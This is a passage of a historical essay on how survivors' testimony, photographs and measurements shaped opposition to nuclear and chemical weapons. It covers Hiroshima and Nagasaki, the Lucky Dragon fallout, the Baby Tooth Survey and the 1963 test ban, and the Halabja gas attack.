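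The pictures also depend on words for their meaning. Wargowski writes that the police in the first photograph are treating burns with cooking oil. According to the original caption, which Drollette (2026) reproduces in *The Manhattan Project first created the Bomb. Then they created its story*, it was transformer oil from the nearby electric railway. The difference is trivial, but nobody could tell from the photograph alone which oil it was.

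### Censorship, and General Groves on radiation

The American occupation authorities confiscated most of the newspaper photographs and film of the two cities. Matsushige's negatives escaped confiscation, but few people saw the pictures until the occupation ended in 1952. Inside Japan, the authorities also tightly controlled information about survivors. Wellerstein (2026) writes in *The political implications of Hiroshima’s scarred “maidens”* that they feared wide discussion of the bomb would encourage anti-American and pro-Communist feeling.

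In the United States, the sensitive subject was radiation. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, took reporters to the New Mexico test site in September 1945 to counter Japanese reports that people were dying from radiation. William Laurence of the *New York Times*, who had also written press material for the project, then reported that the blast had caused the deaths. In November, Groves told a Senate committee he understood from doctors that radiation was "a very pleasant way to die". Drollette describes a wider effort to co-opt the press and play down the human toll of the bombings.

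The first denials may have been honest. The Atomic Heritage Foundation, an American organisation that records the history of the Manhattan Project, explains that the project's scientists had expected the bomb to release radiation but assumed that the blast would kill anyone exposed to it. By November, American doctors had examined patients in both cities, so Groves had much less excuse for his denials. The Japanese government had not helped either, describing radiation poisoning as an "evil spirit" in its report of 23 August, when people were already turning survivors away from their homes.

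Despite censorship, the American magazine *Life* printed two photographs of victims in October 1945. But Wellerstein finds that nearly all other popular photographs of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in the 1940s showed ruined buildings and no injured people.

### Hersey's six witnesses

In August 1946 *The New Yorker* gave a whole issue to Hersey's *Hiroshima*, which describes what the bomb did to six named people. Wellerstein calls it the first publication to really give international audiences a view of the bombing from the side of the bombed. The magazine printed about 300,000 copies, with no photographs alongside the text. The ABC radio network then broadcast a reading of the full text over four evenings, and it soon came out as a book. By the end of 1946 a large American audience had read or heard it.

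One of the six was Kiyoshi Tanimoto, a Methodist minister who had studied in America. Hersey described him running towards the centre of Hiroshima, past people screaming for help under collapsed houses. He could not get through the flames, and there were far too many people for him to help. He later fell ill with radiation sickness and recovered.

Hersey's article made at least some of the people responsible for the bombings uneasy. In February 1947 Henry Stimson, secretary of war in 1945, published a long defence of the decision in *Harper's Magazine*, partly to answer growing criticism. This shows that criticism affected a former official, but he still defended the bomb's use, and Hersey's influence is hard to separate from that of other critics writing at the time.

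Tanimoto went to the United States in 1948 to raise money for a new church. By the end of 1949 he had visited more than 250 American cities and collected about $10,000. In Hiroshima he had preached that looking for someone to blame, American or Japanese, was futile. Takashi Nagai, a Catholic doctor in Nagasaki, went further and called the dead a burnt sacrifice to God. *Assembling peace through dialogue* (2026), by BASIC, a British think tank that works on nuclear risks, points out that Nagai's interpretation directed anger away from the United States and suited the occupation. The authorities let his book *The Bells of Nagasaki* be published in 1949, with an appendix on Japanese atrocities in Manila.

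Survivors who accused nobody therefore had a better chance of reaching American and Japanese audiences in the 1940s, and an American reporter chose what most readers learned about Tanimoto. Tanimoto wrote his own account in 1947, but it lay unpublished in an American archive for decades, according to Múlt-kor's *Előkerült egy hirosimai túlélő eddig ismeretlen visszaemlékezése* (2026) ("Unknown memoir of a Hiroshima survivor comes to light").

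### The pictures of 1952

On 6 August 1952, a few months after the occupation ended, the Japanese magazine *Asahi Gurafu* published Matsushige's photographs in a special issue on atomic bomb damage. Wargowski reports that the issue sold out within hours, went through four reprints and reached a circulation of about 700,000. *Life*, which then sold about five million copies a week, printed two of the pictures that year under the headline "When Atom Bomb Struck – Uncensored".

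Until then most people outside Japan had known the bomb by its mushroom cloud, photographed from the air by American crews. An essay in the New Statesman (2020) argues that American officials spread these pictures as symbols of military might and technical skill, while suppressing photographs of what the bombs did to people. The aerial pictures show the cloud as the men who dropped the bomb saw it, huge and almost beautiful, with any people beneath it too small to see. At Miyuki Bridge the camera was among the people the bomb had burned, close enough to show their torn clothing.

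Wellerstein also distinguishes photographs by their purpose. Official reports on the bombs' medical effects contained photographs of injured bodies, often taken months or years later. These photographs were meant to record the weapon's effects cleanly for readers who might one day have to plan for an atomic attack on their own country, not to provoke guilt or much empathy. So a close photograph of a burned person could lead one reader to pity the victim and another to think about shelters, depending on where it appeared and the purpose of the accompanying text.

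These are historians' and critics' interpretations of the pictures, and they do not measure how viewers reacted. They are plausible, but the contrast can be exaggerated, because the mushroom cloud also frightened people and antinuclear campaigners used it on their posters.

### The Hiroshima Maidens

On 7 May 1955, 25 young women from Hiroshima landed in California for plastic surgery. They had been schoolchildren in 1945, and many of them had been helping to build firebreaks when the bomb exploded. Burns had left them with keloids, thick raised scars that can restrict movement as well as disfigure. The press called them the Hiroshima Maidens. Tanimoto had organised the trip with Norman Cousins, the editor of the *Saturday Review*, and the State Department had approved it with some hesitation. A crowd greeted the women with flowers. Four women gave a speech there on the dangers of the hydrogen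 bomb, which made many of those involved uncomfortable.

The State Department had worried that sympathy for the visitors would feed antinuclear activism. The Independent's *The story of women scarred in Hiroshima* explains how the visit became a story of American surgical skill and generosity instead. News reports often left out that the women needed surgery only because the United States had bombed them, and that thousands of other Japanese women had been scarred for life. Four days after the landing, the television programme *This Is Your Life* told Tanimoto's story and brought him face to face with the co-pilot of the plane that had bombed Hiroshima. Two of the women also appeared, but only as silhouettes behind a screen.

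The visit brought survivors into American hospitals and onto American television, so the public saw far more of them than it had in the 1940s. But most viewers could easily have concluded that their country was making amends. The visit may have made Americans more sympathetic to survivors without making them more opposed to the weapon.

### Nihon Hidankyo and testimony abroad

In Japan the survivors became a political force only after fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test reached a Japanese fishing boat in 1954. The first World Conference against Atomic and Hydrogen Bombs gave them a platform in 1955, and survivors formed Nihon Hidankyo a year later. The word hibakusha seems to have come into common use in Japan only in the mid-to-late 1950s, and in English in the early 1960s. Wellerstein notes that the Japanese had tended to avoid their equivalent of "survivor", apparently because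 it implied some guilt towards those who had died.

*Japanese Non-State Actors’ Under-Recognised Contributions to the International Anti-Nuclear Weapons Movement* (Chin, Govindasamy and Md Akhir, 2022) counts 685 survivors on 175 overseas visits that Hidankyo arranged between 1957 and 2019. Only 12 of those visits took place before 1979, and most of the 12 involved a single person. Tanimoto and others had travelled without Hidankyo, but most organised testimony abroad took place after 1980, too late to influence American decisions about Korea and Vietnam.

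Hidankyo first went to the United Nations in 1974 and petitioned it a year later for a treaty banning nuclear weapons. Forty-one of its members joined a Japanese delegation of 500 at the General Assembly's first special session on disarmament in 1978. The delegation brought roughly 19 million signatures. In 1985 Hidankyo sent delegations to the five nuclear powers recognised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Survivors later spoke at the conferences that led to the 2017 ban treaty.

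In the 1990s, when the World Court was considering whether nuclear weapons were legal, Japanese lawyers also sent photographs, videos and books to its judges and library. Japanese campaigners collected over three million of the four million signatures that accompanied the case. The court's divided answer in 1996 rested on legal arguments and does not show whether the photographs changed any judge's mind.

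### How testimony works

Testimony is good evidence for some purposes and poor evidence for others. Hisako Kimura was eight years old and 1.6 kilometres from the hypocentre when the atomic bomb exploded over Hiroshima. The National Peace Memorial Halls, a Japanese state archive, filmed her in 2005 and offer the recording with subtitles in German and other languages. She says everyone talks about a bright flash, but she did not see it. She remembers coming to under the collapsed house and seeing her grandfather burned all over, his skin hanging down. She lost ten close relatives, including her father.

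Over sixty years, a witness can absorb other people's stories without noticing. Kimura is careful about what she did not see, which is a reason to trust her account of what she saw. She describes what the bombing did to one family, and much of that would never appear in a medical file. Her account can't establish how many people died, or how much a given dose of radiation raises the risk of cancer, which researchers have to work out from thousands of medical records.

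Testimony persuades partly because it attaches the harm to a named person, whose injury the audience can sometimes see. Sumiteru Taniguchi was 16 when the Nagasaki bomb burned his back, and he spent nearly two years in hospital. A photograph of the raw wound, taken in September 1945, came out of American archives in 1970, and he often showed it to his audiences. They saw both the photograph and the man, who was still in pain from the injury decades later. A picture of a ruined street in Hiroshima doesn't show how long the harm lasts, because the city rebuilt its streets. Taniguchi died in 2017 at the age of 88.

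Some witnesses also say things that reflect badly on themselves. Yoshiko Yanagawa, who was 16 in Hiroshima, told audiences that she regretted running for her life past injured people calling for help. An admission like this is harder to dismiss as propaganda than an accusation.

Chin and colleagues treat testimony as highly effective. They quote experts and officials who praise the survivors' contribution, and a young campaigner who said that meeting survivors had changed his life. I don't doubt him, but interviews with campaigners reach people who joined after being moved by a survivor and miss the listeners who went home unmoved.

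### What it cost, and who was left out

Speaking in public meant telling employers, neighbours and possible in-laws that you were a survivor, so many of those who had suffered the most discrimination had the strongest reasons to keep quiet. The Atomic Heritage Foundation describes farmers who refused survivors food in 1945. Employers later refused some survivors jobs, and insurers refused them life insurance. Michiko Murata, who runs a support office for survivors in Tokyo, told the broadcaster NHK that others moved to the city to disappear in the crowd. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *В Японии создают архивы воспоминаний хибакуся* (2026) ("Japan is creating archives of hibakusha memories") reports her remarks.

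The work was also physically hard. Taniguchi flew to Malaysia to speak in March 2016, a month after spending two weeks in hospital. One of the Hiroshima Maidens, Tomako Nakabayashi, died of a heart attack during an operation, according to an Associated Press caption in *The Atomic Bomb's Legacy*.

Audiences abroad mostly met Japanese survivors, and in 1955 they met young women whom nobody could blame for the war. Korean survivors did not fit this image well, because their stories involved a Japanese wrong as well as an American one. Japan had ruled Korea as a colony and brought many of them over as forced labourers. Hiroshima's monument to the Korean dead stood outside the Peace Memorial Park from 1970 until 1999, when the city allowed it inside. People in the Marshall Islands, where the United States tested nuclear weapons from 1946 to 1958, also had a much smaller audience than the survivors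 of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

### Exposure and effect

Hersey's article and the pictures in *Life* could have influenced Americans by 1953. The photograph of Taniguchi's back came out far too late to do so. But the 700,000 copies of a magazine are evidence only of how many people had the chance to look, not of what they concluded.

Japan has had more exposure to survivors than any other country, but its governments have still relied on American nuclear weapons for protection. In July 2026 the defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, said that Japan should discuss nuclear policy "without taboo". A representative of Hiroshima's survivors' groups called his remarks "utterly unforgivable" and said that the divide between survivors and the government had never been so wide, according to Xinhua's *A-bomb survivors' groups in Japan's Hiroshima criticize DM's nuclear-related remarks* (2026). The minister's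 remarks suggest that decades of testimony can leave a government free to reconsider almost any nuclear policy short of first use. They are not evidence against a taboo on first use itself, because Koizumi was not proposing to use a nuclear weapon.

Visitors to Hiroshima may make the same distinction. Koyama (2025), in *The reality of the experiences of the hibakusha*, recalls an Indian tourist on her way to the city's peace museum who saw no problem with possessing nuclear weapons as long as nobody used them.

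### Losing the witnesses

The number of survivors fell by about 8,000 in the year to the end of March 2026, to 91,105. Tuoi Tre News puts the peak at 372,264, in 1981. Survivors' groups have disbanded in 13 of Japan's 47 prefectures. If Nihon Hidankyo decides against dissolving, survivors' children and other supporters will carry on its work. The groups of survivors' children that work with it have 1,999 members.

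The change is already visible at the United Nations. Jiji Press's *Hibakusha Calls for Continued Efforts for N-Arms Abolition* reports that Setsuko Thurlow, who survived Hiroshima as a girl, spoke there on 30 November 2026 at the age of 94. Jiro Hamasumi, the secretary-general of Hidankyo, spoke for the organisation the next day. *Hidankyo Official Urges Action for Nuke Abolition* (2026) gives his age as 80. He told Anadolu Ajansı that his mother was three months pregnant with him when the bomb fell, and that his father went to work about 500 metres from the hypocentre and never came back. Hamasumi is a survivor by any official definition and has lived with the consequences all his life, but he has no memory of the bombing. Masako Wada, another Hidankyo official, was not yet two at the time, and bases her testimony on what her mother told her.

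Hiroshima began training "successors" to speak for survivors in 2012, and Nagasaki did the same in 2014. Trainees spend about three years listening to testimony, practising public speaking and preparing a script and slides, and the authorities then certify them. BASIC counts 239 general successors and 39 who speak for a member of their own family. Their training concentrates on the bombing and leaves out the poverty, discrimination and illness that followed, which is a serious loss if lasting harm is part of what makes testimony persuasive. A few successors have embellished or invented stories, and officials now monitor performances. Successors who misremember have only their script to rely on because, unlike survivors, they did not witness the bombing.

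Less formal storytellers have more freedom. Soshi Hosoi was ten when he began telling the story of Shizuko Mitamura, an 83-year-old Nagasaki survivor, with slides and a paper theatre. With young audiences, he talks about dust from the bomb that spread through the air instead of "radioactive fallout".

Museums and archives are adapting too. *Japans Atombombenmuseum in Nagasaki bekommt eine neue Ausstellung* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that Nagasaki is renewing much of its museum's exhibition for the first time since 1996. *Virtual Reality hält Japans Kriegserinnerung lebendig* (Ziegler, 2026) describes peace groups that use virtual reality alongside eyewitness accounts. A film preserves a survivor's face, voice and exact words, but it cannot answer questions. An AI storyteller, which BASIC discusses for Nagasaki, could answer them, but if it composed new sentences, the audience would hear things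 no survivor had said. BASIC's working group does not reject the idea, but prefers human storytellers and wants survivors consulted on whether AI should have access to their testimony at all.

There is little evidence that any of these substitutes works as well as a survivor. BASIC's case for human storytellers draws on theories of how stories spread and on research into brain activity in speakers and listeners. Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning school classes to hear a survivor, a successor or a recording and questioning the pupils months later, but they would have to do it soon, while survivors can still take part.

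Surveys offer only indirect clues. In a 2025 Japanese Red Cross survey of 1,200 people, half of all respondents but fewer than half of teenagers had heard a first-hand account of the war. Teenagers were also the most likely to call possessing nuclear weapons for self-defence unavoidable, at 32%, according to Swissinfo's *Eighty years after Hiroshima, many Japanese teens see future with nuclear bombs* (2025). In a separate 2022 survey, one in four Japanese teenagers thought the atomic bombings were justified, the highest share of any age group. The loss of witnesses may not explain these views, because young Americans, who have even less chance of meeting a survivor, are more likely than their elders to say that the bombings were not justified.

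## Fallout, the Lucky Dragon and the 1963 test ban

In March 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test dropped radioactive ash on a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. Nobody had attacked the fishermen, and Japan was at peace with the United States. The test helped turn Japan's atomic bomb survivors into a political force. Over the next nine years, people much farther from any explosion learned that nuclear tests were leaving radioactive material in their food and in their children's bones. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing above ground.

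### Castle Bravo and the Lucky Dragon

The test, code-named Castle Bravo, took place on 1 March 1954 at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its planners expected an explosion of about 6 megatons, equal to 6 million tons of TNT, but it reached 15 megatons, roughly a thousand times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. Bravo exploded close to the surface of a coral reef, whereas the bombs of 1945 had exploded high in the air and produced little fallout, the radioactive material that comes back down after a nuclear explosion. The fireball drew up huge amounts of pulverised coral, which mixed with the radioactive debris and began to fall within hours. American officials blamed a shift in the wind, but a later government study, reproduced in the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), attributed the heavy local fallout to the explosion itself.

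The Lucky Dragon No. 5, a tuna boat with a crew of 23, was about 87 miles away, 14 miles outside the danger area on the US Navy's charts. The navy had drawn that area to keep spies out, not to protect anyone's health. Gritty white flakes fell on the boat for about two hours while the men hauled in their lines, and some of them tasted the flakes to see what they were. By evening the crew felt sick. Blisters appeared on the third day, and after a week their hair came out in bunches. When they reached port on 14 March, the boat's owner was so alarmed by their appearance that he sent them to hospital, according to Distillations' *Atomic Tuna* (2026).

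*The properties and health hazards from early nuclear weapon fallout* (2022), a reanalysis by the German armed forces' radiobiology institute, puts the crew's average dose at 2.9 gray. Without treatment, a dose of about 4 gray kills half the people who receive it. The men's blood counts fell for weeks, and in the worst cases the bone marrow almost stopped making new cells.

Lewis Strauss chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme. He suggested that caustic coral dust had caused the burns and that the boat must have entered the danger area. In private he suspected it was a Soviet spy ship. The coral may well have irritated the men's skin, as the German study accepts for people on the islands, but it can't explain their blood counts. By early May the commission's own medical division had reported that it was "unwise to assume" that all the men would recover.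 Officials asked the congressional committee that received the report to keep it quiet.

Aikichi Kuboyama, the boat's radio operator, died on 23 September. The *New York Times* called him the world's first hydrogen-bomb casualty. Japanese doctors found a shrunken, inflamed liver and pneumonia. They thought radiation had damaged the liver, or had at least sped up a hepatitis infection from his blood transfusions. Bugher (1955), in *Cause of Death of Aikichi Kuboyama*, gave the American view that Kuboyama had been recovering satisfactorily from his radiation injury when he developed hepatitis.

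The medical evidence now favours hepatitis as the cause of Kuboyama's death. By early June, he had received 11 transfusions of blood and 51 of plasma, at a time when donated blood often carried the virus. When doctors began testing the 15 surviving crewmen for hepatitis C in 1991, they found it in 12. The German study concludes that his death fits transfusion hepatitis better than radiation, though the question is not fully settled. Either way, the test led to his death, because he needed the transfusions as a result of the fallout.

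### Tuna and signatures

The boat had brought back more than nine tons of tuna, and some of it was on sale before anyone knew about the ash. Yasushi Nishiwaki, a biophysicist in Osaka, took a radiation meter to the city's fish market. A normal fish gave 20 or 30 counts a minute, but one from the Lucky Dragon gave 60,000. Other boats then began to bring in radioactive fish. By the end of June the authorities had destroyed more than 400,000 pounds of tuna, and by December about a million. Shoppers stayed away from the markets, and fishmongers put up signs promising that they sold no radioactive fish.

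The American embassy announced that the danger was negligible outside the test area and that currents would soon make any radioactivity undetectable. A Japanese research ship then found strong radioactivity 350 miles from Bikini and weaker but still significant levels thousands of miles away. Radioactive material was also building up along the food chain, from plankton to small fish to tuna. The scare ended at the end of the year, when Japan gave in to American pressure, adopted a looser limit and stopped checking fish. The United States paid $2 million in January 1955 without admitting liability.

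Fishmongers helped start the protest because they were losing their livelihoods. In April 1954 about 500 fishmongers and sushi dealers met at Tokyo's Tsukiji market and launched a petition against nuclear weapons. Housewives in the Suginami district, who usually get the credit, founded their own campaign a month later. *The Early Days of the Campaign Against Atomic and Hydrogen Bombs* (Nishimoto, 1995) reports that 68% of the district's population signed within a month. The campaign's chairman, the lawyer Kaoru Yasui, refused to call it part of the peace movement, which many people associated with resistance to the occupation. In little more than a year, the national total reached 32.59 million signatures, about a third of the Japanese population.

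At first the campaigners paid little attention to the survivors of 1945. Heiichi Fujii, a Hiroshima timber merchant, wanted survivors to speak at the first world conference against nuclear weapons in 1955. He remembered a member of the local committee objecting that they would stir up a fuss. Fujii got his way, and some delegates stayed in survivors' homes and heard their stories. The following year, survivors founded Nihon Hidankyo.

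Not all survivors drew an antinuclear conclusion from the bombings. In *From Experience to Anti-Nuclear Convictions*, Naono (2023) points out that nearly 20% of survivors polled in the 1950s thought nuclear bombs were necessary, and argues that survivors acquired their antinuclear convictions largely through the movement that followed the Lucky Dragon. Survivors' testimony is usually credited with producing the movement, but in Japan the movement also did much to produce the testimony. The earlier bombings still affected how people took the news. In March 1954 the American ambassador, John Allison, reported that many Japanese wondered why they remained the only victims of atomic bombs.

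Scientists abroad also learned from the ash how the bomb worked. American officials had refused to tell the crew's doctors what was in it, for fear of revealing the weapon's design, so Japanese chemists analysed it. Nishiwaki took the results to Europe and gave them to Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the Manhattan Project during the war. Rotblat worked out that the supposedly clean hydrogen bomb got much of its power from splitting uranium, which produced large amounts of radioactive fallout. He told the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who broadcast a warning on the BBC and then persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a joint manifesto in 1955.

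The protests quickly reached President Eisenhower, who complained to the National Security Council, "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers, and warmongers." India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to tests. The Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected the idea on 30 April 1954, arguing that any political advantage would be brief and the military disadvantages far-reaching. Their view prevailed for the time being.

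### The Marshall Islanders

The fallout also reached more than 230 Marshall Islanders and 28 American servicemen. The 64 people on Rongelap, about 110 miles from the explosion, received an average of 1.6 gray. Two-thirds felt sick within two days. Ninety percent developed burns after about two weeks, and almost all the children lost hair.

The worst damage took years to appear. The islanders had swallowed radioactive iodine with their food and water, which collected in the thyroid, the gland in the neck that controls growth and metabolism. Their thyroids received a dose averaging 7.6 gray. Two boys stopped growing normally. Thyroid lumps began to develop nine years after the test, mostly in people who had been under ten at the time of the test, and the first thyroid cancer followed two years later.

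American forces evacuated Rongelap only after two days, though Strauss later told Dulles they had done so "immediately". American doctors treated and studied the islanders in a secret programme called Project 4.1. Its directive limited discussion of the purpose and findings to people with a "need to know", according to the National Security Archive. When newspapers printed a US marine's letters about burned islanders, the commission denied that anyone had been hurt.

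On 20 April 1954 the islanders' representatives petitioned the United Nations to stop the tests or, failing that, to provide safety instructions and compensation. The United States called their suggestions "eminently reasonable", said the tests served peace and security, and told the islanders they had no medical reason to expect lasting effects. The thyroid cases later showed that the medical claim was wrong. People exposed to Bravo's fallout received no compensation until the mid-1960s. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, the US Supreme Court rejected a Marshallese petition in 2010.

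The islanders' injuries were at least as well documented as the fishermen's, but the United States administered the islands and its doctors held the records. The Lucky Dragon returned to Japan, which had its own hospitals, physicists and newspapers, and millions of people who ate tuna and could imagine themselves as the next victims.

### How strontium-90 gets into bone

In the United States and Europe, public worry came to centre on strontium-90. When a uranium or plutonium nucleus splits in two, strontium-90 is one of the common fragments. A large explosion carries it into the stratosphere, where winds spread it around the world, and rain and snow bring it down over months and years.

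Strontium-90 from fallout closely resembles calcium chemically and follows it through the food chain. Grass takes it up from the soil, cows eat the grass, and some of the strontium passes into their milk. About half of the strontium-90 in the American diet came from milk, according to the Committee for Nuclear Information's *Baby Tooth Survey*, a booklet from around 1960. Children were the main concern because they drank a lot of milk and their growing bones and teeth took in some strontium along with the calcium. Strontium-90 takes about 28 years to lose half of its radioactivity, and in bone its radiation can reach the marrow.

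By 1957 the US Public Health Service was measuring strontium-90 in milk from five cities, and St. Louis had the highest level. The service said that a lifetime of drinking such milk would give a person only about a quarter of the safe exposure. This assumed that radiation was harmless below some dose, which many scientists disputed.

### The Baby Tooth Survey

In August 1958 the biochemist Herman Kalckar suggested in the journal *Nature* that researchers could measure children's exposure from their milk teeth. The crown of a milk tooth forms before birth and in the first year or so of life, and its mineral content hardly changes after that, so a tooth that falls out at seven records how much strontium the child took in as a baby.

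The Greater St. Louis Citizens' Committee for Nuclear Information, a group of scientists and local volunteers, adopted the idea in December 1958. Louise Reiss, a physician, directed the survey with federal money. Schools, libraries, dentists and drugstores handed out forms for recording details of each child's history. A child who sent in a tooth got a button reading "I gave my tooth to science". In one month in the spring of 1960, the survey collected 10,000 teeth. Volunteers catalogued the teeth, dentists examined them, and a laboratory measured the strontium in batches from children born in the same year. The survey ran until 1970. It collected about 320,000 teeth, roughly 100,000 of which nobody analysed, according to UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity*.

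Reiss published the first results in November 1961 in the *Science* article *Strontium-90 Absorption by Deciduous Teeth*, which drew on 20,439 teeth. She showed that teeth and bone took up strontium in the same proportion, so teeth could be tested in place of bone. Rytömaa's *Strontium-90 in Deciduous Teeth Collected in Helsinki from Children Born in 1956-1963* summarises the early St. Louis results, in which strontium-90 levels rose fourteenfold, from 0.18 picocuries (a unit of radioactivity) per gram of calcium in children born in 1949 to 2.56 in those born in 1957.

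Harold Rosenthal, who ran the tooth laboratory at Washington University, found that the strontium in a tooth rose in a straight line with the strontium in milk:

*strontium in tooth = K × strontium in milk*

Both amounts are per gram of calcium, and K is a constant for each type of tooth. For children fed on cow's milk from birth, K was 0.63 for incisors and 0.77 for second molars, so milk with 10 picocuries would produce incisors with about 6.3. Rosenthal reports in *Implications of Environmental Strontium 90 Accumulation in Teeth and Bone of Children* that levels peaked at 10.6 picocuries in incisors and 14.6 in second molars for the period around the end of 1963.

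The survey could not have shown this peak before the treaty, because children born in 1963 did not lose their first teeth until about 1970. Popular accounts often say that it revealed a fiftyfold rise that alarmed Kennedy, but the tooth results published before the treaty showed only the smaller rise. Milk readings showed contamination much sooner, and in June 1963 the monthly average in St. Louis reached 38 picocuries, the highest on record there.

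The survey measured exposure, not illness, and in the early 1970s Rosenthal still described the biological effects of such levels as unknown. *Incisors in the heartland* (Mangano, 2011) cites a 2002 federal estimate that fallout would cause about 15,000 cancer deaths in the United States. Doctors could not have distinguished those deaths from the many millions with other causes. Mangano's group later compared stored teeth and found more than twice as much strontium in those from donors who had died of cancer by the age of 50 as in those from healthy donors. Mangano, who heads an organisation that campaigns on radiation risks, calls these studies inconclusive.

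The results still gave parents something definite to worry about. Nobody could see, taste or feel strontium-90, and it had left no burns to photograph, but a laboratory could measure it in the teeth of children in an ordinary American city. The teeth came from their own children, so parents did not need to pity a stranger or trust a witness to be worried. One parent wrote to ask for any results on the strontium in "our children and what it is doing".

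Who took the measurements mattered too. The Atomic Energy Commission had been measuring strontium in the bones of dead Americans and Europeans since the early 1950s, in some cases without asking the families. That work could not have the same effect because the public knew almost nothing about it. The St. Louis committee published its results and said it wanted people to decide for themselves. It was not quite neutral, since the biologist Barry Commoner, one of its founders, had helped draft a petition against testing that more than 9,000 scientists signed. But the readings did not depend on his politics, and laboratories in other countries found similar increases.

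### What stopped the tests

The testing moratorium of 1958 began a month before the Baby Tooth Survey, so the survey can't have caused it. Fear of fallout was already strong, and it influenced governments partly through their rivalry. The Soviet Union announced a halt in March 1958, just after finishing a large series of tests, and challenged the West to follow. That summer, a conference of experts in Geneva concluded that a network of monitoring stations could detect most violations. The United States and Britain completed their own series and stopped at the end of October. Public pressure made it embarrassing to keep testing, and each side had just got the test results it wanted.

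Rytömaa's measurements of children's teeth reflect the pause in testing. In Helsinki, strontium levels stayed at about 2.6 picocuries in children born from 1958 to 1960, then rose to 6.8 in those born in 1963. The Soviet Union had resumed testing in September 1961 and exploded a 50-megaton bomb, the largest ever, that October. The United States resumed atmospheric tests in April 1962, five months after Reiss's article appeared. Both governments resumed testing despite fear of fallout once they thought their rival was gaining an advantage.

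The Appendix's *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* (2014) claims that the survey persuaded Kennedy to sign the 1963 treaty. Its main evidence is that Reiss's husband, Eric, also a physician, described the results to Congress that year, and that their son remembered Kennedy telephoning Reiss at home. But in September 1961, two months before the first results came out, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed a ban on atmospheric tests. PeaceVoice's *Baby teeth collected six decades ago will reveal the damage*, which is sympathetic to the survey, also notes that Kennedy was already seeking a treaty.

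The survey is more likely to have helped with ratification, which needed two-thirds of the Senate. When Kennedy presented the treaty on television in July 1963, he spoke of children and grandchildren with "cancer in their bones" (quoted in CounterPunch's *Nuclear Fallout and Baby Teeth*, 2022). Fallout was the second of his four reasons for the treaty, after reducing tension with the Soviet Union and before slowing the spread of nuclear weapons and limiting the arms race. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. That margin suggests the treaty might have passed without the tooth results, though we can't tell from the vote how many senators already supported it because of public worry about fallout.

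The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 better explains why agreement came in 1963. It had brought the two governments close to nuclear war, and afterwards both wanted to show they could reach an agreement. In 1959, 1961 and 1962 the West had offered a ban limited to atmospheric tests, and the Soviet Union had refused each time. Western publics were already worried about fallout in all three years. The Soviet Union changed its answer in 1963, and Khrushchev's worsening quarrel with China probably also contributed to that.

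Public pressure was probably the main reason the two sides chose to ban tests that produced fallout, a choice the crisis does not explain. In the treaty's preamble, the parties say they want to end the radioactive contamination of the human environment. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on how to check for them. Other countries could detect an explosion in the atmosphere from a distance, but a small one underground could look like an earthquake. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three.

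The underground exemption also made the treaty acceptable to the armed forces. The Joint Chiefs supported it on condition that the United States kept up a vigorous programme of underground tests, which the treaty allowed as long as no radioactive debris crossed the testing country's borders. France and China did not sign, and they kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The United States tested underground until 1992.

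The treaty was a success for people who drank milk. Strontium levels in children's teeth fell sharply wherever researchers measured them. But a parent in St. Louis could oppose fallout and still want the United States to have nuclear weapons, or even to use them first in a war. The antinuclear movement that Tannenwald credits with much of the taboo included both people who opposed only the fallout and people who opposed the bomb itself, and the treaty met the first group's demand without limiting the number of weapons. Alvarez and Mangano (2022), who think the survey was important to ratification, accept that the treaty did not slow the nuclear build-up. By 1967 the strontium in St. Louis milk had fallen to less than half its peak, but the American nuclear stockpile reached its highest level that year, at more than 31,000 weapons.

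## The Halabja photographs and the ban on chemical weapons

Strontium-90 gave campaigners nothing to photograph, but in March 1988 pictures of civilians killed by poison gas in the Iraqi Kurdish town of Halabja went round the world. Less than five years later, governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans making, keeping or using chemical weapons and requires states to destroy those they have. According to American University's *The Real Impact of Chemical Warfare* (2024), the attack on Halabja "galvanized international support" for the convention. If this common view is right, Halabja is about the best example of victims' suffering helping to abolish a weapon.

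### The attack and the photographers

In mid-March 1988, near the end of the Iran–Iraq war, Iranian troops and Iraqi Kurdish guerrillas captured Halabja. On 16 March Iraqi forces shelled and bombed the town, and people sheltered in their cellars. That afternoon Iraqi aircraft attacked with mustard agent, which blisters the skin and lungs, and sarin, a nerve agent that can kill within minutes. The Trench's *Allegations of Iranian Use of Chemical Weapons in the 1980–88 Gulf War* cites a Médecins sans Frontières team that arrived eight days later and thought the gas had surprised people while they were eating, driving or fetching water.

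Nobody counted the dead accurately, because survivors hurried to bury them in mass graves. The most commonly repeated figure is 5,000. Iran put the number at more than 5,500, and a Kurdish researcher later compiled a list of at least 3,200 names. Space War's *Thirty years on, gas attack still poisons Iraq's Halabja* gives two other early estimates, 2,000 to 3,000 from French doctors and 3,800 from a Belgian toxicologist.

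Foreign journalists reached Halabja in Iranian helicopters, and their first reports appeared on 22 March. Three weeks after the attack, Iran was still flying reporters in. One of them wrote in The Christian Science Monitor's *In the north, Iran wages propaganda as well as military battle* that Iran hoped international condemnation would stop Iraq from gassing Iranian soldiers, which would make it easier to invade Iraq. Iran also sent injured Kurds to hospitals in Europe and New York. Cultural Survival's *The Real Victims of the Iran-Iraq War* describes three girls aged nine to 12 in a New York hospital, in the charge of an Iranian doctor. Iran had not let Kurds living in New York visit them.

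The Halabja photographs were genuine, but the world saw them because one side in the war wanted it to. In an earlier attack, in April 1987, Iraqi planes gassed several Kurdish villages, and 386 people went to hospitals for treatment. Cultural Survival, drawing on Kurdish sources, reports that the Iraqi authorities took them to secret prisons, killed them and buried them to hide their wounds. Kurdish organisations appealed abroad for gas masks and medicine, then and again after more attacks in February 1988, but they had no footage from foreign camera crews to support their appeals.

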